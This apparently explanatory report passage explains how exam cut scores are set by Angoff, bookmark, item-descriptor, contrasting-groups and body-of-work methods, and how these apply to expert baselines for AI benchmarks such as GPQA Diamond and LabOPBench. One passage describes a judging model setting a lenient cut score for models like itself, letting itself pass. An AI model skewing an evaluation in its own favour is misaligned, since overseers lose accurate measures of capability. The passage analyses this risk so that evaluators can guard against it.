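A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two cut scores are equivalent. The study's 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 2.9 points, but it reflected variation between questions, not the choice of raters. The researchers estimated that the choice and inconsistency of raters typically added an error of 2.3 points for the faculty panel and 1.3 for the models. Together, these errors make the difference uncertain by roughly 5 points in either direction. A different ten faculty members might well have set a noticeably different cut score.

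Greater consistency among the models doesn't necessarily mean they're more accurate either. Five copies of one model with fixed outputs would agree perfectly even if they were all wrong. As Kassab acknowledges, different models may agree because they have similar training data and designs. Each model rated the exam only once, so the study doesn't show how much a model's estimates would vary from run to run. Giving both groups the same grade averages may also have made their estimates more similar.

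When the researchers asked the models to define the borderline student, DeepSeek's definition was based on grades near the pass mark, while MedGemma's answer was about the difficulty of the questions and barely described a student. The models' estimates may still be useful predictions, but it isn't clear that they refer to the same performance standard.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't fully replace a panel, because judges also decide what a borderline person should be like, which is partly a question of values, and they can be held responsible for the decision. The researchers recommend using models only to assist human judges. One sensible use would be to flag questions where a model's estimate is far from the panel's, so the judges can check whether they missed something.

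Using models as judges creates a special conflict when the cut score is for other models. Suppose a model can answer 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions and assumes that people find the same questions easy. It estimates the borderline expert's chance at 80 percent on those 60 and 30 percent on the other 40. The cut score is

0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 60

so the model just passes. If the borderline expert's real chance is 70 percent on every question, the correct cut score is 70 and the model should fail by 10 points. The model doesn't need to intend any favoritism for this to happen. A similar model from another company could make the same mistake, so excluding the model under test might not be enough.

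A company that chooses the judging model and writes its instructions could also try several combinations and report the cut score that suits it best. An independent human panel should therefore set the final cut score before anyone sees how the tested models performed. If the panel uses estimates from judging models, it should record its own first and publish both sets.

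## Setting a cut score on an ordered list of questions with the bookmark method

An Angoff panel has to estimate the chance of success on each question separately, which even experienced teachers have found hard to do accurately. In the bookmark method, examiners do part of this work in advance by arranging the questions from easiest to hardest using real people's results. Each judge then decides how far down the list a borderline expert would get. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, trace the method to 1996. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) cites an estimate from 2001 that more than half of US states used it for their school tests.

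### How judges place a bookmark

Examiners give the questions to a large group of people and fit an item response model, such as the Rasch model, to their answers. They then print the questions in order of difficulty, one to a page. A question with partial marks appears once for each mark, so one worth three marks takes up three pages. This lets a panel judge multiple-choice and open-ended questions together, which Lin (2006) lists as one of the method's strengths in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*.

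Each judge works through the booklet from the first page. For every item, they ask whether the borderline person's chance of answering correctly is at least the response probability (RP), which most panels set at two in three. The judge places a bookmark where the answer changes from yes to no. If the test has a higher level, the judge pictures the borderline person for that level and continues from the same page. The Council of Europe's manual on linking exams to the CEFR advises judges to look at the remaining pages as well, because they may then want to move a bookmark.

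Judges usually place their bookmarks again after discussion. The National Research Council's judges placed theirs three times, and before the last round they learned what share of adults would fall into each level. The panel's cut score is the median or average of the judges' cut scores.

Conventions differ on where the bookmark goes. The National Research Council's judges put it on the first item that the borderline person would probably get wrong. In the examples below, it goes on the last item that the person would answer correctly with the chosen probability. In the Council of Europe's manual, judges write down the pages of both items, and the cut score is usually based on the earlier page.

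### From a bookmark to a cut score

Under the Rasch model, a bookmark corresponds to an ability of

θ = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))

Here b is the difficulty of the bookmarked item and ln is the natural logarithm. The result, θ, is the ability at which someone has the chosen chance of answering that item correctly.

Suppose a test has five items with difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a judge places the bookmark on the third.

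| Response probability | Calculation | Ability at the cut | Expected score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 + ln 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 1 + ln 2 | 1.69 | 62% |
| 4/5 | 1 + ln 4 | 2.39 | 73% |

The last column comes from adding up the chances of success on all five items. With an ability of 1.69, the chances are 0.94, 0.84, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21, which add up to 3.08 expected correct answers out of 5. A model that scores 65 percent would be above the cut score for the first two response probabilities and below it for the third, even though the bookmark is on the same item each time.

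It is a mistake to count the pages up to the bookmark and use that number as the cut score. Cizek and colleagues give an example from a British reading test for 11-year-olds, worth 50 points. Twelve judges placed bookmarks for the lowest level, and none of them went past page 6. Yet the cut score was about 15 points, because a pupil who has a two-in-three chance on the sixth page also has a smaller chance of earning each of the 44 later points. (The module gives the judges' average ability as −1.594, but the twelve values it lists average −1.65. The difference has little effect on the cut score.)

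### Do judges adjust to the response probability?

In theory, the choice of response probability shouldn't affect the cut score. A judge who has to be more certain of a correct answer should stop at an easier item, but the formula should then add a larger amount to that item's difficulty, which would cancel out the change.

The National Research Council tested different response probabilities in July 2004, using questions from a 1992 survey of adult literacy. It divided 42 adult education specialists into groups that used response probabilities of 50, 67 and 80 percent. Each cut score came from 8 to 10 judges. The table gives their median results for the "intermediate" literacy level, in the order 50, 67 and 80 percent.

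| Kind of literacy | Page of the bookmark | Cut score | Adults below the cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose (39 items) | 23.5, 20, 20 | 277, 270, 289 | 48%, 44%, 56% |
| Documents (71 items) | 54, 51, 43.5 | 213.5, 255, 263.5 | 19%, 38%, 44% |
| Quantitative (42 items) | 26, 25, 30 | 284, 307, 349 | 52%, 68%, 89% |

If the judges had adjusted fully, the three cut scores in each row would have been the same. For prose and documents, the judges moved their bookmarks in the right direction but not by the right amount. For quantitative literacy, the judges who had to be 80 percent certain placed their bookmarks latest, when they should have placed them earliest. As a result, the share of adults below the intermediate level ranged from 52 to 89 percent, depending on the instructions.

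Across levels and kinds of literacy, most differences between cut scores were statistically significant, but most differences between bookmark placements were not. Some of the variation may still reflect who was in each small group. But when the National Research Council repeated the exercise in September with another 30 judges and items from a newer survey, all using a response probability of 67 percent, the median cut scores changed by no more than 21 points, whereas changing the response probability had moved them by as much as 66.

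In a randomized experiment reported in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020) assigned content experts to a response probability of either 67 or 80 percent, and the two groups produced substantially different cut scores. The researchers question whether experts can make the consistent judgments that the method requires.

In a questionnaire, 27 of 37 judges in the literacy study correctly described which way they would move their bookmarks under a different response probability. Knowing how far to move them is much harder, because it requires knowing how quickly the borderline person's chance of answering correctly falls from one page to the next. The bookmark method therefore still requires some estimation of probabilities, which is the main objection to the Angoff method.

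Specialists also disagree about the best value. The method's developers recommend 67 percent, partly because they think "two times out of three" is easy to imagine. Others prefer 50 percent with the Rasch model because it makes the ability at the cut equal to the item's difficulty. Judges in the literacy study, however, found 50 percent hard to apply. The National Research Council considers a strict value such as 80 percent suitable for licensing exams, where it is important to be sure that someone has mastered a skill. It chose 67 percent for the literacy survey, which has no consequences for individuals. It also decided that its findings were not enough reason to reject the method.

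That decision was reasonable for a survey, but the results are more troubling for claims about expert-level AI. A developer could make the same panel's standard look easier or harder by changing the response probability, a number few readers would notice. Developers should therefore fix it before anyone sees the models' scores, and publish it with the cut score.

### Gaps between items

Even a perfectly consistent judge can set only the cut scores that the booklet allows. Suppose a judge believes that the borderline expert has an ability of 1.69. On the five-item test above, a response probability of 2/3 puts the bookmark on the third item and gives the correct ability cut of 1.69. With a response probability of 1/2, the bookmark stays on the third item, because the expert's chance on the fourth is only 42 percent, and the cut falls to 1.00. With a response probability of 4/5, the bookmark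 moves back to the second item and the cut is 1.39. These three cuts correspond to expected scores of 62, 50 and 57 percent, although the judge has the same expert in mind each time and makes no mistakes.

The placement convention matters for the same reason. With a response probability of 1/2, basing the cut on the third item gives an ability of 1.00 and a score of 50 percent, while basing it on the fourth gives 2.00 and 67 percent. These differences are large because the test has only five items, but longer tests have gaps too. On the British reading test, no page corresponded to an ability between −2.35 and −1.52, so no judge could choose a cut score in that range. Two of the judges ended up at the bottom of this gap and the other ten at or just above the top.

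Wyse treats such gaps and judges' inconsistency as possible sources of bias, which can combine. He analyzed the Angoff method and Mapmark, a version of the bookmark method. The potential bias for whole panels noticeably affected the share of students above two of the three Mapmark cut scores and one of the three Angoff cut scores. An ordered list is therefore not necessarily more accurate than separate estimates. Adding items near the likely cut score would make the gaps smaller.

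### When the order is wrong or the model doesn't fit

Judges also have to accept the printed order. Suppose a judge thinks the borderline expert would get page 10 wrong but pages 11 to 15 right. Placing the bookmark before page 10 leaves out five items the expert could answer, and placing it after page 15 includes one the expert couldn't. The judge may have misjudged page 10, or the people whose answers determined the order may have had different training from the experts the judge knows. Discussion can sometimes reveal which is true, but the bookmark's position doesn't show that the judge disagreed with the order.

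The items may have no single correct order. The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. If it rises more steeply on some items, one item can be harder than another at a response probability of 50 percent and easier at 75 percent. The British test had this problem. Its pages followed the items' difficulty, but the ability needed for a 67 percent chance of success was slightly higher on page 5 than on page 6. The three judges who stopped at page 5 therefore set a slightly higher cut score than the seven who went on to page 6.

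The Dutch testing organization Cito uses a chart to deal with this. The Council of Europe's manual explains that each item appears as a horizontal line, running from the ability needed for a 50 percent chance of success to the ability needed for a higher chance, such as 75 or 80 percent. A short line means the chance rises quickly with ability. Judges draw a vertical line where they want the cut score and can see at once which items the borderline person would master fully, partly or not at all. They can also draw the line in a gap between items.

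Guessing is a further problem because the Rasch model leaves it out. On two-option questions, someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will be right about two times out of three. A judge who takes the usual response probability of 2/3 literally would count this person as having mastered the item. With a response probability of 1/2, even someone who knows nothing would qualify. Judges need to know whether the stated probability includes lucky guesses, and the statistical model has to treat guessing the same way.

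The usual standard errors may also be too small. Fitzpatrick, in *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies*, modeled variation both within and between groups of judges. The resulting estimates of error tended to be larger than traditional ones, and in simulations the wider confidence intervals were more likely to contain the true cut score. (A simulation can have a true cut score because the researcher chooses it.)

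### Matching items to level descriptions

Language testers also use the bookmark method. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* describes how a panel of eleven used it to separate people with low reading ability from functional readers. An expert group first described what weak readers probably can and can't do. The examiners then ordered the items with the Rasch model and used a response probability of 67 percent.

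For tests linked to the CEFR, some examiners prefer a variant called item-descriptor matching. Judges still receive the items in order of difficulty, but they decide which level's description best matches the knowledge and skills each item requires. They don't imagine a borderline person or estimate a probability. This suits the CEFR because its "can do" statements already describe every level.

In an example from the Council of Europe's manual, one judge assigned items 11 to 21 to these levels:

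A2, A2, A2, B1, A2, B1, B1, A2, B1, B1, B1

The judge's levels don't follow the order of difficulty exactly, so the method defines an uncertain region, called the threshold range. It begins after three A2 judgments in a row and ends before three B1 judgments in a row. Here it covers items 14 to 18, whose difficulties run from −1.63 to −1.20. The midpoint, about −1.42, is a reasonable cut between A2 and B1. If many A2 items are harder than many B1 items, the range becomes too wide to be useful.

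Judges no longer have to consider the response probability, but the calculation of the cut score still depends on it. The manual gives an example of two groups of judges who make identical decisions. One group's booklet lists the ability needed for a 50 percent chance on each item, and the other's lists the ability needed for a two-in-three chance. Every number in the second booklet is 0.69 higher, so the cut score rises from −1.42 to −0.72. The manual calls the resulting standards "arbitrary to a large degree". Examiners could at least state which probability they chose and use the same one each time.

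In *Linking ISE Digital to the CEFR*, Kanistra (2025) applied item-descriptor matching to speaking and writing in ISE Digital, an exam from Trinity College London that covers all six CEFR levels. Before the exam launched, fifteen panelists studied the CEFR scales, practiced the method and then used pilot data to assign tasks and candidates' performances to levels in an online workshop. Kanistra reports that agreement among the panelists was high and that the cut scores classified candidates consistently enough for a high-stakes exam.

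Consistent classification doesn't show that the people who receive a B2 meet the description of B2. The study also compared cut scores with results from DIALANG, a retired diagnostic test linked to the CEFR, but this comparison covered listening and reading, for which Kanistra used a different method. Kanistra works for the exam board, so an independent panel's results would be valuable. The University of Bremen's *Exploring the feasibility of using the Item Descriptor (ID) method* notes that language testers have done little research on the method. Kanistra's book-length *Evaluating the Item Descriptor (ID) Matching Method* (2026) compares online and face-to-face workshops.

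AI developers could use item-descriptor matching if they described several levels of skill, such as trainee, qualified practitioner and specialist. Describing only the expert level wouldn't be enough, because judges also need to recognize the items that belong below it.

### How many human answers a benchmark would need

Most AI benchmarks lack enough human answers to rank their items by difficulty. Under the Rasch model, if n people answer an item and their abilities are close to its difficulty, the standard error of that difficulty is roughly 2/√n. About ten people tried each game in ARC Prize's study. With ten answers per item, the standard error is about 0.63, and two items whose true difficulties differ by half a unit will appear in the wrong order about 29 percent of the time. With 100 answers per item, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the chance of a wrong order falls to about 4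 percent.

Unanimous results are even less informative. If everyone answers an item correctly, there is no way to tell from the data whether it is fairly easy or extremely easy. In Kang and colleagues' guided-search test, unanimous answers would leave nearly half of the items without a clear place in a booklet.

Participants don't each have to answer every item. In the 1992 literacy survey, people received different but overlapping sets of items, and no one answered them all. A developer could do the same, but collecting 100 answers to each of 500 items would still take 1,000 people if each answered 50. That is feasible for a benchmark of everyday reasoning but far more difficult for advanced research tasks, since even a well-funded study such as TasteVal tested only 24 experts.

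A benchmark built from existing exam questions may already have plenty of human results. Large numbers of schoolchildren have answered PISA and TIMSS questions, but the order of difficulty based on their answers may not hold for adult specialists. Romero and colleagues' difficulty scale can't replace human results because it relies on language models' estimates. For an expert-level cut score, the answers used to order the questions should come from people whose abilities range from somewhat below the borderline to somewhat above it.

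A single ordered list may also not describe anyone's abilities well when a benchmark covers many fields, because a doctor and a lawyer would rank medical and legal questions very differently by difficulty. The National Research Council hoped to choose one set of cut scores for literacy as a whole. It couldn't, because the survey's designers had placed prose, document and quantitative items on separate scales, and nobody could tell whether a given prose item was harder than a given document item. A benchmark covering medicine and law would likewise need a separate booklet and cut score for each.

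The items also have to be easy enough for the borderline expert to master some of them. If that person has a 10 percent chance of answering each question correctly, a judge using a response probability of two in three would not count any question as mastered. The panel could conclude only that the cut lies below the ability needed to master the easiest item. A lower response probability would let the judge place a bookmark, but it is hard to call a 10 percent chance of success mastery. Very hard benchmarks would therefore need some easier questions before a panel could use this method.

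### Ordering the items by models' answers

Researchers who fit item response models to AI benchmarks often use answers from AI models because collecting them is much cheaper than recruiting people. These answers work for comparing AI models or finding a smaller set of questions that ranks them the same way. But a booklet ordered using these answers is unsuitable for human judges, because the order reflects the questions' difficulty for AI models.

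Suppose the five items from the earlier example are labeled A to E, from easiest to hardest for people. The borderline expert has an ability of 1.69, masters A, B and C at a response probability of 2/3, and has an expected score of 62 percent. For models, the order from easiest to hardest is C, D, B, A, E, and a developer uses the models' answers to assign these items difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

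A judge who knows the borderline expert well says yes to C and no to D, so places the bookmark on C, the first page. The formula gives an ability of −0.31, which corresponds to an expected score of 29 percent. If the judge looks ahead, sees that the expert would also master B and A, and moves the bookmark to A, the ability rises to 2.69 and the expected score to 77 percent. Neither score is close to 62 percent, even though the judge was right about every item.

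The number also has no clear interpretation. On a scale based on models' answers, an ability of 2.69 describes a model with a two-in-three chance of answering item A correctly. Only the judge's bookmark connects that scale to the borderline expert, and the order of the pages has distorted the bookmark's placement. Adding more models would make the estimate of the scale more precise but would not fix this problem.

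Developers who can't collect enough human answers would do better to use a method that doesn't require an ordered list, such as the Angoff method or the basket method, which examiners used for DIALANG. In the basket method, judges put each item into a "basket" for the lowest level at which a person should be able to answer it correctly. In the Council of Europe manual's example of a 50-item test, a judge puts two items in the A1 basket, seven in A2 and twelve in B1, so someone needs 21 correct answers to reach B1. The manual warns that this method tends to set lower standards than others, because it doesn't count the harder items that a person at B1 would also get right.

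## Setting a cut score from groups of known experts and non-experts

Some methods set the cut score by comparing the test scores of real experts and non-experts. Judges decide who belongs in each group, both groups take the test, and examiners look for the score that best separates them. Angoff and bookmark panels judge questions instead, and most have to predict how an imaginary borderline expert would answer them. Supervisors and teachers assess other people's skills all the time, so judging people comes more naturally than estimating probabilities. According to Zieky and Perie, the best data for setting a cut score are the scores of real people whom qualified judges have assessed.

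### The contrasting-groups method

In the contrasting-groups method, judges first agree on what counts as adequate skill. They then classify test takers as qualified or unqualified using evidence other than test scores, such as their work on the job. Judges shouldn't see the scores until they have finished, because they might otherwise use the first few people's scores as a standard for everyone else.

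Zieky and Perie set four conditions for these judgments. The judges must know both the person's skills and the level required. They must consider only the skills that the test measures, and they must judge those skills as they are at the time of testing. They must also give their true opinions, which is less likely if they have a reason to be strict or lenient. Judges can easily break the second condition without noticing. For example, a teacher who is asked about a student's writing may also consider the student's handwriting or punctuality.

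Examiners next calculate the percentage of qualified people at each score. When few people have the same score, this percentage tends to jump up and down from one score to the next, so examiners smooth it, for example by averaging each figure with its two neighbors. They should choose the smoothing method before collecting the data, so nobody can accuse them of picking one that gives a convenient result. The cut score is usually the score at which half of the people are qualified.

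### Where the cut falls

Suppose experts average 70 points on a benchmark and non-experts average 45. Suppose also that the groups are the same size and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two curves cross halfway between the averages, at 57.5. Above that score, a person is more likely to be an expert than a non-expert. A cut score set there is 1.25 standard deviations from each average, so about 11 percent of each group falls on the wrong side.

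This cut treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious and assumes equal numbers of experts and non-experts. When the standard deviations are equal, the general formula is

C = (E + N)/2 + s²/(E − N) × ln(k × r)

Here E and N are the averages of the experts and non-experts, and s is their standard deviation. The cost ratio k is how many times worse it is to pass a non-expert than to fail an expert, and r is the number of non-experts for every expert. If passing a non-expert is three times as bad, the cut is

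57.5 + 100/25 × ln 3 ≈ 61.9

At this score there are three experts for every non-expert. This matches Zieky and Perie's rule that if passing an unqualified person is three times as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score should be where 75 percent of people are qualified.

| Situation | Cut score | Non-experts who pass | Experts who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups and equal costs | 57.5 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
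| Passing a non-expert is three times as bad | 61.9 | 4.6% | 20.9% |
| Nine non-experts for every expert, equal costs | 66.3 | 1.7% | 35.5% |
| Non-experts average 55, equal costs | 62.5 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Non-experts average 55, and passing one is three times as bad | 69.8 | 6.9% | 49.3% |

Raising the cut from 57.5 to 61.9 roughly doubles the number of experts who fail but reduces the total harm. If failing an expert counts as one unit of harm, the total for 100 experts and 100 non-experts is about 42 units at the lower cut and 35 at the higher one.

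Few people can say offhand how much worse one mistake is than the other. Zieky and Perie suggest asking them to imagine 100 people, half of them qualified, whom they must either all pass or all fail. Someone who would fail them all is then asked about a group with 70 qualified people, and so on until they can't decide. If that happens at 75 qualified people, they consider passing an unqualified person three times as bad as failing a qualified one.

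For AI, which error is worse depends on the purpose of the cut score. A hospital choosing a system to translate discharge letters would probably consider it worse to pass a weak system than to reject a good one. A developer looking for dangerous capabilities should worry more about missing a capable model. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut falls to about 53.1.

### The comparison group

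If the non-experts average 55 instead of 45, the cut that treats both kinds of error as equally serious rises from 57.5 to 62.5, although the experts' scores haven't changed. A model that scores 60 would be above the lower cut but below the higher one. If passing a non-expert is treated as three times as serious as failing an expert, the higher non-expert average puts the cut almost as high as the experts' own average, and about half of the experts would fail.

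A developer could lower the cut score for expert level by comparing experts with beginners. The cut would still separate those two groups well, but it wouldn't show where expertise begins. In ordinary exams, judges classify all test takers or a representative sample of them, so the unqualified group includes people who only just fall short. Researchers who recruit only obvious experts and obvious novices leave out the people in between, who matter most for placing the cut. For a claim about expert level, the comparison group should include people close to that level, such as trainees who have almost finished.

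Recruiting the two groups separately also fixes their relative sizes. A study with 100 experts and 100 non-experts has one non-expert for every expert, even if the reference population has nine. Examiners who already have everyone's scores can avoid this problem by choosing people by score, such as ten from each five-point interval, and then asking judges to classify them. The share of qualified people at each score will then be roughly right. Researchers who recruit by group have to supply the ratio themselves. The right ratio isn't obvious when the test taker is an AI model, so a developer should at least state the one it used.

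The two groups should also be large. Zieky and Perie consider 100 people per level a reasonable goal, though not a strict rule. If only one candidate in ten is unqualified, finding 100 unqualified candidates means classifying about 1,000 people. In the first example above, random samples of 100 experts and 100 non-experts would give the cut a standard error of about 0.7 points. With five people in each group, it would be about 3.2 points.

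This effort lets examiners estimate how often a cut score will fail experts or pass non-experts. According to Zieky and Perie, no other method allows this. An Angoff panel can estimate what a borderline expert would score, but not how many experts would fall below that score.

### Judging people and judging questions

Van Nijlen and Janssen compared Angoff and contrasting-groups judgments in *Modeling Judgments in the Angoff and Contrasting-Groups Method of Standard Setting* (2008). Angoff judges who follow the method should expect less success on harder questions. Judges in a contrasting-groups study should be more likely to classify higher-ability students as qualified. The researchers fitted a statistical model to both sets of judgments to see how closely each followed the expected pattern.

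The contrasting-groups judgments were more closely related to the students' ability than the Angoff judgments were to the questions' difficulty. This supports the idea that people are easier to judge than questions, at least in the setting studied. It doesn't show that the contrasting-groups cut score was in the right place, because judges could rank students perfectly and still set the standard too high or too low.

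### The borderline-group method

The borderline-group method needs fewer judgments because judges only have to identify real test takers whose skills are neither quite adequate nor clearly inadequate. The cut score is the median of those test takers' scores.

Examiners use the median because a person with a very high or low score probably didn't belong in the group. Suppose five people judged to be borderline score 52, 58, 60, 61 and 95. The mean is 65.2, but the median is 60, and it would still be 60 if the last person had scored 75.

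If the scores are close together, the method is working well. A wide spread can mean that the judges had different standards in mind or considered skills that the test doesn't measure. They may also have used "borderline" for people they didn't know well enough to judge. The main difficulty is that few people are borderline, and they can be hard to identify.

Language testers have used similar logic. Pill and McNamara, for example, based their pass mark for the Occupational English Test on speakers whom clinicians considered borderline. The clinicians didn't know the speakers, so they judged them by their performance on the test. Zieky and Perie allow this when the test is the best available evidence of someone's skill, as with speaking tests and essays, provided the judges don't see the scores.

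For an AI benchmark, a panel could ask supervisors to name colleagues who have just begun to work without supervision, then invite those people to take the test. Their median score would be a useful check on an Angoff panel's estimate for the same level.

### The body-of-work method

The body-of-work method applies the idea of contrasting groups to samples of work. A judge reads all of one person's written answers to a test and assigns the whole set to a level, such as "expert" or "below expert". Examiners have already marked the answers, but the judge does not see the marks.

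The judges usually work in three stages:

1. In training, they sort five to eight sets of answers and discuss their decisions.
2. In range finding, they sort about 30 sets that cover the full range of scores. This shows roughly where the cut must be.
3. In pinpointing, they sort another 20 to 30 sets from the part of the range where they disagreed.

In Zieky and Perie's example, every judge puts work scoring below 46 in the lower of two levels and work scoring from 61 to 71 in the higher one. The judges disagree only about scores from 46 to 60, so the cut score must fall in that range, and the next round concentrates on it.

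Examiners then find the cut with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the judges' yes-or-no decisions:

P(expert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x − c)))

Here x is the score of a set of answers, a is how steeply the curve rises, and c is the cut, the score at which a judge is equally likely to choose either level. If a is 0.2 and c is 60, work that scores 60 has a 50 percent chance of an "expert" judgment, and work that scores 65 has a 73 percent chance. A panel that considers passing a non-expert three times as bad as failing an expert would require a 75 percent chance and set the cut at about 65.5 instead.

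Cizek and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented language arts test worth 50 points. Twenty judges sort 40 samples of work into four levels, which requires three cuts. After the first round, the cuts are at about 20, 29 and 39 points, but the levels overlap a lot. Some judges put work in the second level that scores as high as work others put in the fourth. Cizek and colleagues describe this much overlap as common in a first round.

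Cizek and colleagues describe another way to calculate the cut. Judges divide each level into low, middle and high, and examiners then average the scores of all the work in the two groups next to the boundary, such as "high basic" and "low proficient". This method is simple, but the result can be skewed if one group contains many more samples than the other.

### Why it suits open-ended tasks

A multiple-choice answer sheet shows which options someone chose but little about how they chose them. A written diagnosis, a translation or a computer program provides much more evidence, and experts are used to judging such work as a whole. They can also judge essays and short answers together.

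A panel can also notice differences that a total score hides. Suppose two medical translators both score 80. One lost points for clumsy phrasing, while the other wrote elegantly but changed the dose of a drug. The panel might well call only the first an expert, but no cut score could separate them. If this happened often, the curve would be shallow, which would suggest that the marking scheme gives dangerous mistakes too little weight. The developer should fix the marking scheme before setting a cut score.

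Reading takes a lot of time, however. If 30 people complete a benchmark with 100 open-ended tasks, each judge has 3,000 answers to read. A developer could show judges only some of each person's answers, but the selection would have to cover the same skills as the full benchmark.

### GPQA's specialists and non-specialists

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, partly follows a contrasting-groups design, although its developers wanted hard questions, not a cut score. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from outside it then tried to answer them. The outsiders could search the web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

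*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that on the 448-question benchmark, the specialists, who had or were pursuing PhDs, answered 65 percent correctly and the outsiders 34 percent. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25 percent. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the specialists knew about 53 percent of the answers and the outsiders about 12 percent.

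The midpoint between the two groups' scores is 49.5 percent. Discounting mistakes identified in retrospect would raise the specialists' score to 74 percent and the midpoint to 54 percent. The specialists' unadjusted score is a better basis for a cut score, because neither the outsiders nor the AI models get a similar adjustment.

Even 49.5 percent is only a rough guide. The group averages don't show how much scores varied within each group, and without that we can't find where the two groups' score curves cross or estimate how many people would fall on the wrong side of the cut score. The specialists qualified through their education, which is weaker evidence of skill than a judgment of their work. Web access also probably helped the outsiders. If they had done no better than guessing, the midpoint would have been 45 percent.

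### How choosing the questions widens the gap

Most reports on AI models use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its developers kept questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This makes the subset harder for people without the right training, but it also exaggerates the gap between the original groups.

Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and every specialist has a 65 percent chance of answering each one correctly, while every outsider has a 34 percent chance. Two specialists and three outsiders try each question. Developers keep the question if both specialists and at most one outsider answer it correctly.

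| | Specialists | Outsiders | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original people, on the questions kept | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 60% |
| New people, on the same questions | 65% | 34% | 31 points | 49.5% |

The questions that were kept are no different from the others. The specialists happened to get them right and the outsiders happened to get them wrong, and new people won't have the same luck. A model that scores 55 percent would be below the midpoint between the two groups' scores if it is calculated from the original answers, but above it if it is calculated from new people's answers.

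Some questions require more specialist knowledge than others, and Diamond probably also contains a larger share of those that truly require it. Separating this effect from luck requires testing new people. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* lists a human expert baseline of 69.7 percent for Diamond and credits it to the original paper. OpenAI published the same figure in 2024 after recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, so OpenAI is the more likely source. The figure is only slightly above the 65 percent for the whole benchmark and far below the perfect score that the selection rule would give the original specialists. An unbiased estimate of the gap between experts and non-experts would also require testing a new group of non-experts.

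Current models score well above all of these midpoints. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 percent, closer to the outsiders' score than to the specialists'. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports that by September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 95.45 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20 percent and Grok 4.6 94.70 percent. The best of these models missed only 9 of the 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations. A cut score based on GPQA's groups would now pass all the leading models, so it would not help anyone choose between them.

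### Ten people in a chemistry test

The LabOPBench study's design could produce a usable cut score. Li and colleagues published each participant's total on the 100 questions for five undergraduates and five PhD participants, all with hands-on laboratory experience. The undergraduates scored between 27.4 and 34.4 percent, and the PhD participants between 40.8 and 48.4 percent. The questions weren't selected using these participants' answers, so the gap between the groups doesn't have the selection bias in Diamond's.

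The midpoint between the two groups' averages is about 38.5 percent, and four of the eight AI models scored above it. But any cut between 34.4 and 40.8 percent would separate these ten people perfectly, and from two to seven models would pass depending on the cut chosen. Logistic regression can't identify a single best cut in that range. Because the two groups' scores don't overlap, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step that fits equally well anywhere in the gap.

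The lack of overlap is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if none of five randomly chosen PhD participants falls below the cut, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of all such people who would fall below it runs from 0 to 43 percent. The midpoint also depends on which AI system marks the answers. It is 37.2 percent with GPT-5.5's marks, and five models pass. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks, it is about 39.8 percent, and three pass.

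Even a precise cut score would only separate undergraduates from people with PhD-level training, which may not be where expertise begins. The 22 people who helped write and review LabOPBench's questions might be closer to most readers' idea of an expert. Twenty of them had at least five years of laboratory experience, and eight had more than ten. They couldn't take a test they had worked on, but people with similar experience could form a third group. With 100 people in each of the three groups, the researchers would need to collect and mark 30,000 open-ended answers, compared with 1,000 in the original study.

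## Why methods disagree and how a cut score is defended

Panels using the Angoff, bookmark and contrasting-groups methods often set cut scores that are far apart, even when they start from the same description of a borderline expert. If the methods worked perfectly, the scores would be about the same. A developer who reports a single cut score therefore has to explain why readers should accept it when another method might have given a different one.

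### How far apart cut scores can be

In 1989 Richard Jaeger, a testing specialist, reviewed 12 studies that compared standard-setting methods. The studies contained 32 pairs of cut scores, each from two methods applied to the same test. Kaftandjieva reports that the higher cut score was on average 5.3 times the lower one, and that the ratio ranged from 1 to 42.

That average exaggerates the usual gap. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, put the median ratio at about 1.5. If both figures are right, the ratios in the half of the pairs with the larger gaps must have averaged at least 9. A ratio of 42 is possible only if one method put the cut score near zero, which on a test of 100 questions means no higher than 2.

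Smaller gaps between cut scores can still change many people's results. *Performance Standards* (Linn, 2003) describes a 60-item reading test for eighth-graders on which four methods gave cut scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48. About 2 percent of students would have failed with the lowest cut score and 29 percent with the highest. Across Jaeger's 32 comparisons, the stricter method typically failed 2.7 times as many people as the more lenient one.

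When Kentucky introduced new school tests in 2000, it tried three methods on each of 18 tests, including the newer Jaeger-Mills procedure. Committees of teachers then considered all three results and recommended a final cut score. The table shows what share of students would have counted as "proficient" or better in reading.

| Method | Elementary school | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
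| Bookmark | 56.5% | 61.0% | 27.1% |
| Contrasting groups | 29.4% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| Jaeger-Mills | 15.3% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Committees' recommendation | 57.2% | 51.0% | 27.5% |

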